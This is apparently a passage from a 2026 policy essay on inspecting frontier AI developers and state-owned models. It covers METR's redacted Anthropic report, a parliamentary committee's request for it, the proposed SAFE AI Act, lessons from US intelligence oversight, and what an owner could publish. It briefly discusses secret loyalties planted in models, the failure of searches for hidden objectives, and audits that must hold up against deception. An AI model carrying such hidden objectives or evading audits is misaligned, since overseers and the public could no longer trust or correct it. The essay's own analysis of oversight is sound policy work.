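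Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this. A public owner should not let the developer cancel such a check, because it would show how the developer's use of computing power compares with its promises about safety.

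### A parliamentary committee asks for the full report

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused a week later. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work but called the information highly commercially sensitive.

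Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He recognised the case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that Anthropic could still show them to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for the report by 11 December.

Byrne's argument is strong, because showing the report to a committee that keeps it secret would not help Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic could reply that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and that politicians have more to gain from leaking than METR does. But if that were reason enough to withhold the report, METR, a private nonprofit, could see evidence about a possible public danger while elected representatives could not.

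Governments do not always get access to the models either. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. In a written answer in December, the Foreign Office nevertheless assured an MP that the AI Security Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). The answer did not mention any model that the institute had been unable to test.

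### How much assurance an inspection gives

Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest level, they check the company continuously, using methods that would still work if it tried to deceive them.

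Transluce's six-week pilot seems to belong near the bottom of this scale. METR's arrangement with Anthropic probably ranks somewhat higher because METR's staff can look at internal systems directly. It is still far from the top because Anthropic decides what to exclude and METR relies largely on the company's own records.

A state that inspected its own model would eventually need the highest level of assurance, because the government might plant a secret loyalty in the model, and an inspection that relied on the government's honesty could not rule this out. Nobody can yet provide that level of assurance for a frontier model. OPEN-1B's exact training records come from a very small model, and searches for hidden objectives still miss many of them.

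### The SAFE AI Act

US Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have proposed giving inspectors legal authority. They announced the plan in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and then released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Maloy is the only Republican backer. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast models' abilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start.

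*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two other bills in Congress, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would restrict releases the most, by requiring the regulator to approve each advanced model.

The companies currently decide how much weight to give inspections. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that inspection may achieve little if it does not influence decisions about development. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, a company could no longer send inspectors away when their findings became embarrassing, and the findings could lead to an order.

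But the Commerce Secretary serves the president, so the inspectors of a publicly owned model would answer only to its owner unless they also reported to the legislature.

### What happened when legislators kept the secrets

Legislatures have long overseen secret work. After investigations in the 1970s exposed abuses by American intelligence agencies, both houses of Congress set up permanent intelligence committees. Their members and staff can see classified material, question officials in private and recommend cuts to an agency's budget, but they are not allowed to reveal what they learn.

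The committees' members learned that the National Security Agency was collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls. Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, considered this an abuse. At an open hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the agency collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was false, but Senate secrecy rules prevented him from saying so.

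Three months later, Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the programme to the public by leaking documents about it. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised collection on this scale, and Congress ended it. The committee had been told about the programme, but most of its members supported it, so a dissenting member could do little.

METR is in a better position than Wyden was, because it can tell the public when Anthropic has removed important evidence. Transluce would be closer to Wyden's position if it found a serious fault in one of OpenAI's internal models. A law on inspecting public models could give a minority of inspectors the right to publish a warning that leaves out the secret details when they think officials have misled the public.

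Inspectors also need control of their own files. While the Senate committee investigated the CIA's use of torture, its staff had to work on computers the CIA provided. In 2014 the agency's own inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly accessed the committee's files. METR's team at Anthropic uses company equipment, and OpenAI supplies devices to Transluce. These arrangements protect the companies' secrets, but inspectors of a state's model should be able to keep copies of their evidence where the developer cannot read or delete them.

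### What an owner could publish without the weights

A public owner can keep a model's weights secret and still publish a lot about it. Some American states already require private developers to disclose some of this information. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models.

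| What the owner could publish | What a citizen could check |
|---|---|
| The charter and system prompt | Whether the model's answers follow its declared principles |
| A summary of the training data | Which sources and languages the owner says it used, and which it left out |
| Test results, with the auditors' level of access | Whether a new version is safer than the last, and how far to trust the answer |
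| Incident reports | Whether the same failure keeps happening, and whether the owner admitted to failures reported elsewhere |
| Reasons for releasing, changing or withholding the model | Whether officials followed their own rules |
| A fingerprint of the training record | Whether inspectors later examined the same record that the owner had when it trained the model |

Some of these items need editing before publication. If a test measures how well a model can help someone make a weapon, the owner could publish the score and conclusion but not the questions or answers. A data summary could name the main collections without revealing personal records or the exact mixture. The owner should publish the whole charter because it carries less risk and determines how the model answers political questions.

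The fingerprint would be a hash, like those Gensyn published for OPEN-1B. If a later government let new inspectors examine the record, the inspectors could recalculate the hash, and any citizen could compare it with the one the owner published when training ended. A match would show that nobody had altered the record since then, but not that the original record was complete.

Most citizens would probably find the reasons for decisions more useful. An owner that withheld a model as Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview could name the dangerous ability, say who had access and why, and set a date for reviewing the decision. A hospital without access could then ask its member of parliament to challenge the decision before the model's abilities became widely available.
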